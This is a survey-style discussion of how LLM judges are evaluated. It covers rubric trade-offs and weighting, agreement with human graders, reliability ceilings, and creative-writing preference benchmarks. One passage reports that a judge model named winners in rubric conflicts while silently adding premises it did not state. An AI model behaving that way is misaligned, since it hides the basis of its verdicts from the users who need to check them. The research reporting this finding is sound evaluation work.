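| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second. Nobody disputes the marks, but the rubric doesn't establish a winner.

The *interval test* detects such cases. Let x_k be A's mark on criterion k minus B's mark, and let w_k be the weight of that criterion. The gap between the two total scores is

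gap = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d.

A program finds the lowest and highest gaps that any permitted weighting can produce. A wins under every permitted weighting if the lowest gap is above zero, and B does if the highest is below zero. Otherwise, the rubric does not support a winner. In the travel example, the gap runs from −0.40 to 0.40, so the result is undecided.

Adding a premise can settle the case. Suppose the rubric's owner decides that naming two options and mentioning cost should together carry at least 60% of the weight. The gap then ranges from 0.20 to 0.40, so A wins. Narrowing the permitted weights can decide more cases, but it never changes a winner the test has already established.

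If the rubric gives no information about the weights except that every criterion counts for something, one response beats another only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

### Do judges notice that the rubric is undecided?

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench from simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. A program checked each response on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In 2,566 of the 4,200 pairs of responses, one response was at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. Another 289 pairs were equal, and the remaining 1,345 were conflicts, where each response was better on at least one criterion.

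In the first test, judges saw only a list of which response won each criterion, not the responses themselves. The prompt included the strict rule, an instruction to mark conflicts as undetermined, and a ban on majority voting. Six open models with reasoning turned off got every non-conflict pair right but still named winners in some of the conflicts. Mistral Small did so in 9% of conflicts, GLM-4-9B in 81%, and the other four in between 10% and 26%.

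Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the responses to see which choices persisted. The models chose the same response in both orders 577 times, and every time it was the one that won more criteria. When the criteria were evenly split, no model made a consistent choice. This suggests that the models often resorted to counting wins, although many of their other choices depended on the order.

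The prompt included exact instructions for handling a conflict, so these errors are failures to follow a stated rule and don't measure how often judges make hidden assumptions with ordinary rubrics. Turning on reasoning almost eliminated the errors. In a test of every possible combination of results on five criteria, three models with reasoning broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts.

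A further test used the responses themselves and a much stronger judge, GPT-6.1-sol, which read 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for 400 judgments. The judge never named a winner when the prompt included the strict rule, but it named one in 176 judgments (44%) when the prompt left the trade-offs unspecified. In 119 of those, or 29.8% of all 400, it did not state the premise it had added.

This matters more in some conflicts than in others. Most people would prefer a correct answer to one that is wrong but includes a required word, and might not think this needs explaining. Pan and colleagues calculated that 496 of the 1,345 conflicts would have a clear winner if correctness mattered at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as each of the other criteria. It is reasonable for a judge to assume this, but if it doesn't state the assumption, a user who disagrees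 can't correct it.

The prompt's output format, which changed along with the instructions about trade-offs, may also have contributed. Of the 119 replies, 52 contained only the criterion results and a verdict. On more open-ended questions, GPT-6.1-sol reported a conflict and still chose a winner in 36 cases, and it stated its premise in 29 of them.

### What better reasoning can repair

Reasoning helps a judge apply a given rule, and it can help the judge recognize a conflict and explain what would settle it. But reasoning can't establish whether this user cares more about cost or brevity, because neither the rubric nor the responses contain that information. A very capable judge might guess well from context, but it would still be adding a premise.

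Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that the judge will score the individual criteria as people do. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol on 23 pairs for which four human raters agreed about every criterion and the criteria conflicted. Even with the strict rule, it named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. Each time, it had applied the rule correctly to its own marks, but those marks showed no conflict. (A separate audit of human scores in the same paper found that a correct rule can also give the wrong answer for one person when it uses another person's marks.)

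### Setting the weights

Many systems give every criterion the same weight, which is itself a choice about priorities. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this choice can go wrong. A user asks for the capital of France. One response correctly answers Paris, while the other gives a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing. If the rubric has one criterion each for correctness, a heading and a friendly closing, the wrong answer wins by two criteria to one.

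Asking a language model for numerical weights helps only a little. Yang and colleagues instead ask it which of two criteria matters more, for every pair and in both orders. They put the results in a table. If criterion i is more important than criterion j in both orders, the entry a_ij is a fixed number α and a_ji is 1/α. If neither is more important or the two answers disagree, both entries are 1. The weights are the solution to

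Aw = λw,

where A is the table, w is the list of weights and λ is the largest number for which a solution exists (the principal eigenvalue). In the capital example, suppose α is 3, correctness beats both of the other criteria, and those two tie. The weights come out as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If the comparisons contradict one another, the model gets a chance to revise them.

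With the human rubrics from RubricBench, this method raised accuracy from 77.1% to 79.5%. Asking for numerical weights directly gave 77.8%. On five other benchmarks, the gains over equal weights ranged from 1.3 to 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues chose α and another setting separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated these figures slightly. The method also needs many more comparisons for long rubrics, since 10 criteria require at least 90 and 30 require 870.

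A gain of 2.4 points is small next to the 22 to 28 points that judges gained when human criteria replaced their own. Most of the benefit on RubricBench therefore comes from having the right criteria, even with crude weights. Small differences can still matter in training. When Yang and colleagues used the scores as rewards for Qwen2.5-3B, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, rose from 16.7% to 23.5%, compared with 19.1% when the weights were equal. The weights still reflect GPT-4.1's judgment of what matters, but the rubric's owner can inspect and change them.

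Other methods change the weights for different reasons. Shen and colleagues reduce the combined influence of criteria that tend to pass or fail together, so that three versions of one requirement don't count three times. This scored 73.3% on JudgeBench, compared with 72.4% for weights from a language model and 70.0% for equal weights. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that under equal weights, a doubtful verdict on tone counts as much as a near-certain verdict on length.

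Some evidence suggests that minor criteria are harder to mark reliably. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of AI research assistants, agreement between the two judges (kappa) was 0.48 on "nice-to-have" criteria, 0.57 on supporting criteria and 0.53 on core ones. The differences are modest, and agreement on the core criteria was only 0.31 for the top-ranked assistant, so giving a criterion more weight does not make the judge's verdict on it more trustworthy.

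Adding weighted marks can also hide differences, since two responses may earn the same total by passing different criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. They model the probability that a response of quality z passes a criterion as

P(pass) = Φ(a(z − b)),

where b is the criterion's difficulty, a measures how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The reward is the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of passes and fails, so two responses with equal totals can receive different rewards. A small model trained with these rewards satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria on average than one trained with ordinary totals, though each result comes from one training run.

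The formula assumes that better responses are more likely to pass every criterion. This may be reasonable for a checklist of medical facts, but it doesn't fit the travel example, where it is hard to explain several options in under 12 words. When criteria conflict, a single measure of quality can't replace deciding which ones matter more.

### Is it practical to decline?

The strict rule gives no winner whenever criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues tested this rule on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared language models on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. The rule decided 78% of 30,425 comparisons. When the rule and the person both had a winner, the two differed only 0.9% of the time.

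The researchers then required each criterion to have between 20% and 40% of the weight. This decided another 756 comparisons, or 2.5% of the total, but 3.9% of these decisions were wrong. Learning the weights from examples was less reliable. In another dataset, they used up to four of each rater's earlier choices to restrict the weights. This decided 110 more comparisons. Humans had a clear preference in 106 of them, and the decision was wrong in 16 of those (15%).

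These results suggest that declining to pick a winner would leave fairly few comparisons undecided, but HUMAINE has only four criteria, and people often preferred the same response on all of them. On the deliberately difficult pairs in Multi-Crit, each response won at least one criterion for 69% of the prompts. Longer rubrics make conflicts more likely. If two drafts differ on n criteria and each criterion is independently equally likely to favour either draft, the chance that all of them favour the same one is 2 × 0.5ⁿ, which is 12.5% for four criteria and 0.2% for ten. Real criteria are correlated, so the true figures would be higher, but the strict rule would still leave most comparisons undecided under a long rubric with no limits on the weights.

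Undecided cases can be useful when people are available to review them. On HUMAINE, Pan and colleagues used equal weights to decide nearly all the comparisons, then flagged the verdicts that the 20-to-40% limits did not support. The flagged verdicts were 8.3% of the total but contained 54% of the errors. An editor who can check only a small share of a judge's decisions could start with these.

Withholding a judgment is harder in training, because the usual procedure needs a score for every response. Treating each conflict between criteria as a tie would teach the model nothing about how to handle the trade-off. A developer who wants the model to learn a particular balance between thoroughness and brevity has to put that balance into the reward.

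## What agreement with human graders does and does not show

Most tests of judges use human grades as the reference, so every disagreement counts against the judge. But people often disagree with each other about writing, and they sometimes miss errors that a judge detects. A judge can also agree with people because it has the same biases. The level of agreement therefore doesn't always show how well a judge grades.

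### Consistency, agreement and validity

A judge has *consistency* if it gives the same verdict when it regrades the same text, *agreement* if its verdicts match people's, and *validity* if its verdicts measure the quality named in the rubric.

A judge can score consistently, agree with human graders, or measure what the rubric specifies without doing the other two. Suppose a rubric is meant to grade summaries for accuracy, but the human graders mostly reward length. A judge that scores summaries by their first letter is perfectly consistent, but its scores neither agree with the human scores nor measure accuracy. A second judge rewards length, as the human graders do, but its scores vary by a point or two between runs. Its averages over many runs agree closely with the human scores but don't measure accuracy. A third judge checks for factual errors but misses different ones each time. Its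 averages track accuracy, but its single scores are unstable and often contradict the human ones.

Real judges are often consistent without being valid. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on chatbot answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had a repeat reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But when given each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would choose each position 50% of the time.

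Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges each score 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human graders. Disagreement among the humans can't explain this low correlation, because the average correlation between pairs of them was 0.967. Human graders don't usually agree so closely. They may have done so here because the answers came from a tiny GPT-2 model and many were obviously bad.

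The human annotations are a less certain reference in *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), where a judge marked passages in stories for five African communities. On the Hausa stories, the judge's overlap with its own earlier runs was 0.82 out of 1, but its exact overlap with the human annotations was 0.08. The annotators also agreed with one another much less than the judge agreed with itself, so we can't tell from the 0.08 how many of the judge's choices were wrong.

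### When a constant answer looks accurate

If 95 of 100 essays meet a criterion, a program that passes every essay is right 95% of the time without reading any of them. Marks on many criteria for student writing are this lopsided. In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), two instructors independently graded each of 55 research proposals on 36 criteria and each of 110 student reviews on 24. Their average agreement, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.79 on the proposals and 0.89 on the reviews, but Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was only 0.20 and 0.13. On several criteria, a single mark made up more than 90% of those given.

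By contrast, a few texts can determine the result of a chance-corrected measure such as kappa. Suppose two graders each fail 5 of 100 essays. If they have three failed essays in common, they agree on 96% of the essays and kappa is 0.58. If they have only one in common, they still agree on 92%, but kappa falls to 0.16. Zyska and colleagues therefore consider raw agreement more informative for their most lopsided criteria. Readers need both figures, along with the share of texts that received the most common mark.

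In RewardBench, the arrangement of the data can produce either error because the files always list the better response first. A judge that always answered "first" would be right every time, while kappa would be zero for any judge that made even one mistake, because the reference labels never vary. When Norman and colleagues randomized the order, kappa was between 0.62 and 0.90.

They also warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' chatbot test, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three equally common labels, as they describe, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, because the 85% leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them.

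### How much expert readers disagree

Peer review provides the best evidence on expert disagreement because conferences collect several reviews of every paper. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice had separate committees review the same papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment, in 2014, when the organizers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of 882 papers in 2021. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have differed on about 35% of papers.

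*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that one of the 2021 committees accepted 206 papers and the other accepted 195, but only 99 papers were accepted by both. The committees agreed on 77% of all decisions, which gives a kappa of about 0.35. A committee that rejected every paper would have agreed with either of them about as often.

The newest figures come from ICLR, another machine learning conference. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) analysed 125,048 first-round reviews of 40,458 papers submitted for 2027. They estimate that two reviewers' underlying opinions of the same paper correlate at 0.19, down from 0.27 in 2023. In their simulation, a second set of reviewers would accept 47% of the papers the first set accepted, compared with 32% if acceptance were random.

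Between 2023 and 2025, when ICLR's rating scale stayed the same, the spread of ratings for a single paper fell slightly, so reviewers had not become more erratic over that period. But the estimated spread between papers fell by a third, and the same amount of disagreement makes papers harder to rank when they are closer in quality. Huang found no clear trend in final decisions from 2017 to 2025 and estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers. Huang used scores from after the reviewers' discussions, and Arbuzov and colleagues found no trend in those scores either.

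*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, an independent reviewer agreed 61.0% of the time.

Discussion makes reviewers agree more, but it may not make them more accurate. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' ratings of a paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers conferred. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar score changes without adding new information about the papers. The correlation rose to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real replies can correct a reviewer's mistakes, so the simulation doesn't show that discussion does harm. But at NeurIPS 2021, where two committees reviewed the same papers, the correlation between their average scores barely changed, from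 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after. If graders confer before settling their scores, their agreement can therefore make those scores look like a more reliable reference than they are.

Some expert readers agree much more closely. In *RAVEL* (2026), pairs of writing experts who scored texts by language models reached a kappa of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.87. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile that found "an extremely high level of interrater agreement" on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. This may be because those texts varied more in quality than papers submitted to a leading conference.

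Experts can also see the same fault and score it differently. The two instructors who graded one proposal for Zyska and colleagues both noticed that it didn't clearly state a research question, but one gave it 1 out of 2 for that criterion and the other gave it 0.

### The ceiling that noisy human scores impose

Suppose a judge and a human grader both respond to a text's true quality, and each makes independent random errors. A grader's *reliability* is the share of the variation in their scores that comes from true quality. The correlation between the two sets of scores is

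observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge's reliability × human reliability).

If the judge's reliability is 0.9 and the human's is 0.5, their observed correlation can't exceed √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.67, even if their true scores are identical. A judge with no random error could reach only 0.71. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.40 for noise with the same formula gives a true correlation of 0.40 / 0.67, or about 0.60, so this judge would still fall well short of a perfect correlation.

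Averaging several human graders raises the ceiling. If one grader's reliability is 0.5, the average of five has a reliability of 0.83, and the ceiling for the same judge rises from 0.67 to 0.87. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) applies the formula to a speaking test in which 80 raters scored fluency. One rater's reliability was 0.37, and the average of all 80 had a reliability of 0.98. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between a single rater and the average, close to the measured 0.62. A perfect scorer could reach a correlation of 0.99 with the average, so a judge can outperform a typical human rater and still have a lot of room to improve.

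The ceiling on the correlation between judge and human scores holds only if their errors are independent. If the judge and the humans both favour long texts, the correlation can exceed the ceiling even if neither measures quality well. Some texts also divide graders more than others, and *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) offers a way to estimate the ceiling when they do.

Reliability also depends on which texts people grade. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. A standard reliability statistic, which measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers, was 0.52 for both the model's marks and the correct marks, which contained no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing only the spread of quality among the answers moved the statistic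 from 0.01 to 0.68. A ceiling calculated for one collection of essays may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same graders.

### Repeat runs and noise floors

Judges add noise of their own. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. This flip rate was only 4% to 6% for the typical question, but it exceeded 20% for 28% of questions and reached 56% for one. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50.

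This was a hard test with small, older judges. Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so position bias may have caused some of the flips. A more deterministic setting reduced the flips but did not eliminate them.

Having the same judge repeat a verdict doesn't remove that judge's particular biases. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used 350,000 judgments to estimate the *noise floor* of several benchmarks, which is the smallest difference between two AI systems that a benchmark can reliably detect. With one judge and the usual number of questions, the floors ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points. Most of those comparisons used other benchmarks, so the 17 that used MT-Bench are the fairest test. All 17 improvements were below the MT-Bench floor.

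More questions can't fix this, because the reliability of a single judge approaches a limit:

limit = σ²(systems) / (σ²(systems) + σ²(systems × judges)).

The first variance measures real differences between systems, and the second measures how much judges differ in which systems they favour. The number of questions isn't in the formula for the limit. For MT-Bench, the limit was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and 0.80 with only the six current judges. Anand's floor concerns whether a different judge would confirm the result, so a difference below the floor may still be real by one judge's standards.

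Pairwise grading raised the limit to 0.99 in a smaller test, but the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

Human raters were less consistent than LLM judges on the same kind of measure. For a set of news summaries, Anand divided the variation caused by raters favouring different systems by the real variation between systems. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for LLM judges, 0.34 for three experts and 0.67 for five crowd workers. Anand describes the judges as "more self-consistent than human experts", but the measure compares raters with one another and doesn't test whether each would repeat a verdict. Anand also acknowledges that this one older task probably makes the judges look better than they are. *APRES* (2026) likewise found that committees of LLM reviewers can be more consistent than the NeurIPS committees.

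Greater reliability brought only a modest gain in agreement with the experts. When Anand went from 10 summaries and one judge to 50 summaries and nine judges, reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose from 0.60 to 0.71. The judges identified 23% to 32% of the experts' top three systems, compared with about 19% by guessing.

Technical faults can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. In Anand's study, the service that relayed requests to the models at first returned stored copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeated requests. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges always gave the same judgment when asked again.

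### Predicting a choice from someone else's scores

Pan and colleagues, who built TradeoffBench, also ran a test without an LLM judge. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then make an overall choice. A program predicted each person's overall choice by applying TradeoffBench's strict rule to criterion scores.

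Predictions based on the person's own criterion scores were wrong in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). The error rate rose to 28.8% (780 of the same cases) when the predictions used the average scores of the other three people. Averaging did not cause the increase, because when Pan and colleagues used one other person's scores on 2,175 cases, the error rate was still 29.4 percentage points higher than with the person's own scores.

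The 0.6% doesn't prove that people reach an overall choice by weighing the criteria, because they may have picked a favourite first and scored the criteria to match, a form of halo effect. The audit also can't distinguish lasting differences in standards from carelessness or passing moods.

### Noise or different standards?

If human disagreement is mostly noise, it explains part of the judges' shortfall. A judge that matches a reviewer's choice between two papers 60% of the time does about as well as another reviewer would. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes the same argument about grants, where the correlation between reviewers' scores is usually weak to moderate. But noise can't explain the results of Tiwari's judges, because the human graders in that study agreed almost perfectly with each other.

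The ceiling formula also counts every difference between graders as error, although some differences are not errors. The grant paper notes that reviewers often disagree systematically because they emphasize different aspects of a proposal. Suppose one editor cares about plot and gives three stories 5, 1 and 3.5, while another cares about prose and gives them 1, 5 and 3.5. The third story has the highest average even though neither editor would choose it, so a judge trained on the averages would learn a standard that neither editor holds.

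In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) found that experts who scored about 300 product ideas with a shared rubric often had near-zero agreement on exact scores. Among the experts in language technology, alpha, a measure of agreement, ranged from −0.23 for whether users need the product to 0.48 for market size. The researchers then gave language-model judges examples of past scores, either from the expert whose score they had to predict or from other experts. On most criteria, the judges predicted better with that expert's own examples.

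Random error alone could not produce this result, because a person's past random errors don't help predict new ones. Some of the gain may come from learning how strict an expert is, which a simple correction could adjust for. But strictness alone doesn't explain why judges given the expert's own examples also did better on a coarser test, identifying the stronger ideas.

Both explanations are therefore partly right, to degrees that depend on the task. When a rubric sets out one editor's priorities, the best reference is that editor's own grades, or those of people trained to apply the same priorities. To measure the noise, researchers can ask each grader to mark some of the texts again after a delay. If graders repeat their own marks but differ from one another, averaging erases real differences in standards. Averaging mostly removes noise if graders disagree with their own earlier marks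 as often as they disagree with each other.

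## Evidence from creative writing

An evaluator can reject many bad answers by finding a mistake, such as a wrong fact or a broken instruction. Finding mistakes helps less in choosing between two competent stories, where originality, voice and emotional effect matter more. On several tests of this kind, untrained evaluators do little better than guessing. But the same evaluator can do well on one test and badly on another, and comparing those results gives some clues about what it responds to.

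### Choosing between two competent texts

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the obvious differences between the texts being compared. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, first appeared in 2025 and contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres: functional documents, promotional writing, nonfiction, fiction, internet humour, poetry, scripts and role-play.

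Two creative-writing teachers drafted the assignments and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them. One assignment was to write a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cupboard. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every assignment. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the assignment. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair of responses if at least two of three annotators favoured the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths were not too different.

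The four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% and the 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%, where guessing gives 50%. The table shows all seven reward models and four of the judges.

| Evaluator | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
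| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | LLM judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | LLM judge | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | LLM judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

Doubao, Gemini and RM-Mistral did better than chance, although Ying and colleagues call both averages indistinguishable from it. Random guessing on 1,200 pairs would nearly always give a score between 47% and 53%. These three scored higher, so their judgments clearly reflected something the annotators valued. Newer models would probably do better.

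Only one of the three generative reward models reached 81.8%, the figure the paper highlights for generative reward models as a group, and it did so only in English. The other two scored between 50% and 63%. The average for all three across both languages is 64.6%, which is still well above the scalar models' average. But the three models belong to one family, and a scalar model matched or beat two of them in English. All three write out their reasoning, so reasoning alone can't explain why one did so much better than the others.

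Two rows of the results also look wrong. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B come from different developers and differ greatly in size, yet their English scores are identical in seven of the eight genres and one point apart in the eighth. One row is probably a copying error. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reprints the Skywork row, so it may repeat the error. Leaving out both rows raises the scalar average to 54.7%, which doesn't change the overall finding.

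### Large swings in small genres

Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly on 80.0% of the English poetry pairs but only 34.8% of the English script pairs. For o3, the figures were 72.0% and 21.7%. Ying and colleagues interpret differences like these as evidence that evaluators rely on superficial features of each genre.

Some genres have too few pairs for their scores to be reliable. The scores for Chinese poetry, such as 18.2%, 54.5% and 81.8%, are almost all multiples of one eleventh, which implies about 11 pairs. AceMath's 18.2%, one of the lowest scores in the study, would then be 2 correct choices out of 11. The same reasoning gives about 11 Chinese script pairs, 23 English script pairs and 25 English poetry pairs. Random guessing on 23 pairs could easily produce a score anywhere from 30% to 70%.

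Chance doesn't fully explain the results on the English scripts, where 13 of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50% and three got only 4 of the 23 pairs right. The judges may have scored low because their rubric differed from the annotators'. The annotators had criteria for each genre, which for scripts included believable dialogue, clear motivation, stage directions, sound effects and props. The judges' prompt mentioned only creativity, style and emotional resonance. A judge might reasonably choose the more moving script while the annotators chose the one a theatre could stage. The low scores therefore don't show how well these judges would have applied the annotators' criteria.

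Despite the check, length also remains a clue to which text was preferred. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. An evaluator that simply favours longer texts might gain a few points.

### Learning the taste of one community

Scalar reward models do much better when trained on the kind of preference the test measures. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people respond to shared prompts with stories and readers vote on them. The test set contains 2,480 pairs of stories, and the story with more votes in each pair counts as the better one.

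Votes depend on more than quality, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner appeared later than the loser, so that it couldn't have won by collecting votes for longer. They also balanced the lengths, because the winner was the longer story in 65% of the pairs. Without this balancing, a model trained on the data learned to prefer the longer story in most cases.

They then used the Bradley–Terry method to train a scalar model on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum. It agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge, reached 73%, while the weakest small open models scored 58% to 60%.

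A scalar model can therefore learn a fairly consistent taste in fiction without a written rubric, but that taste comes from one forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke, which an editor of literary fiction might value less.

The scalar model also did worse on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote stories for 40 prompts, the scalar model ranked them, and 46 crowdworkers compared the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt. They preferred the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time. That is a modest advantage for stories at opposite ends of a ranking, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same pairs.

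### Preferring AI prose to human prose

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combines five existing datasets into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which has 4,729 pairs. The table compares two prompted judges, the commercial AI-text detector Pangram, and a small reward model the researchers trained.

| Dataset | Pairs | Texts compared | GPT-4o | o3 | Detector | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
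| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | Human and AI | 7.5% | 67.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice | 144 | Human and AI, or two AI | 56.2% | 85.4% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
| LAMP-test | 1,206 | AI drafts and edited versions | 37.8% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | 300 | Two human | 47.7% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 67.3% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | Two AI | 55.4% | 59.6% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Average of the five | | | 40.9% | 64.3% | 65.0% | 74.3% |

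GPT-4o preferred the AI text in more than nine out of ten Synthetic Mirror pairs. In one example from the paper, a language model compared a passage by Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux with an AI version of the same restaurant scene. The AI version states that this was the moment the narrator first saw social class. The judge praised the AI version's emotional depth, apparently mistaking a plain statement of the theme for depth, and found Ernaux's passage literal and fragmented.

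This bias may not show up in tests that contain only AI writing. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested a widely used method of scoring stories and found that it chose correctly in 94% of pairs of AI stories but only 54% of pairs with one human and one AI story.

A system can score well on the benchmark without assessing quality. The detector's 65.0% beat every untrained judge because in Synthetic Mirror the human text is always the better one. The trained model learned from 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and versions of them that professional writers had edited, so it may also owe part of its score to recognizing AI prose. It did no better than o3 when people had written both texts, and no better than chance on LM Arena, where members of the public had voted on chatbot answers. Its 74.3% average gives each dataset equal weight, and falls to 70.0% if every pair counts equally.

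The trained model must do more than detect AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked nine professional writers to rank AI drafts and AI edits of those drafts, so the model could not match their rankings by telling human writing from AI writing. It agreed with the writers 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when its scores for the two texts differed by more than one point out of ten.

A judge's accuracy on creative writing can vary widely between benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on LitBench, 49% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench and 46% on the Writing Quality Benchmark. The tests differ in whose preferences they use and in whether people or AI systems wrote the texts, and either difference could explain much of the gap.

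### Does written reasoning help?

Ying and colleagues conclude from RM-R1's results that evaluators may need to reason before they can judge creative work. But across their own LLM judges, the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was only 0.08. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow varied preferences, also provides evidence against this conclusion. A scalar model scored 67.7% on its writing tasks, while a generative model scored 62.4%, lower than the generative model's 65.7% on reasoning tasks.

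In LitBench, Fein and colleagues trained one generative model to output only its choice, A or B, and another to write an explanation first. The first reached 78% accuracy and the second 72%. They suggest that the explanations add noise when the task is to judge a story.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite using story pairs from LitBench. At all five model sizes tested, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than judges that gave only an answer.

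The two teams taught their models to reason in different ways. Fein and colleagues trained theirs to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with only 70% of the votes. Raychev and colleagues used reinforcement learning and rewarded any reasoning that ended in the correct choice. They also tried imitation on a model with 4 billion parameters. Its accuracy was 60.0% before training, 64.7% after it imitated a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. In both studies, then, imitation was a weak way to teach a judge to reason about stories.

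The 83.2% is not comparable with LitBench's 78% because the correct answers came from a different source. Raychev and colleagues trained a large model on the Reddit votes and used its choices as the correct answers. Those choices matched the votes 79% of the time. A model's choices are probably easier to predict than those of thousands of readers. The answer-only judges were trained to imitate correct answers, without reinforcement learning, so some of the reasoning judges' advantage may come from the training method.

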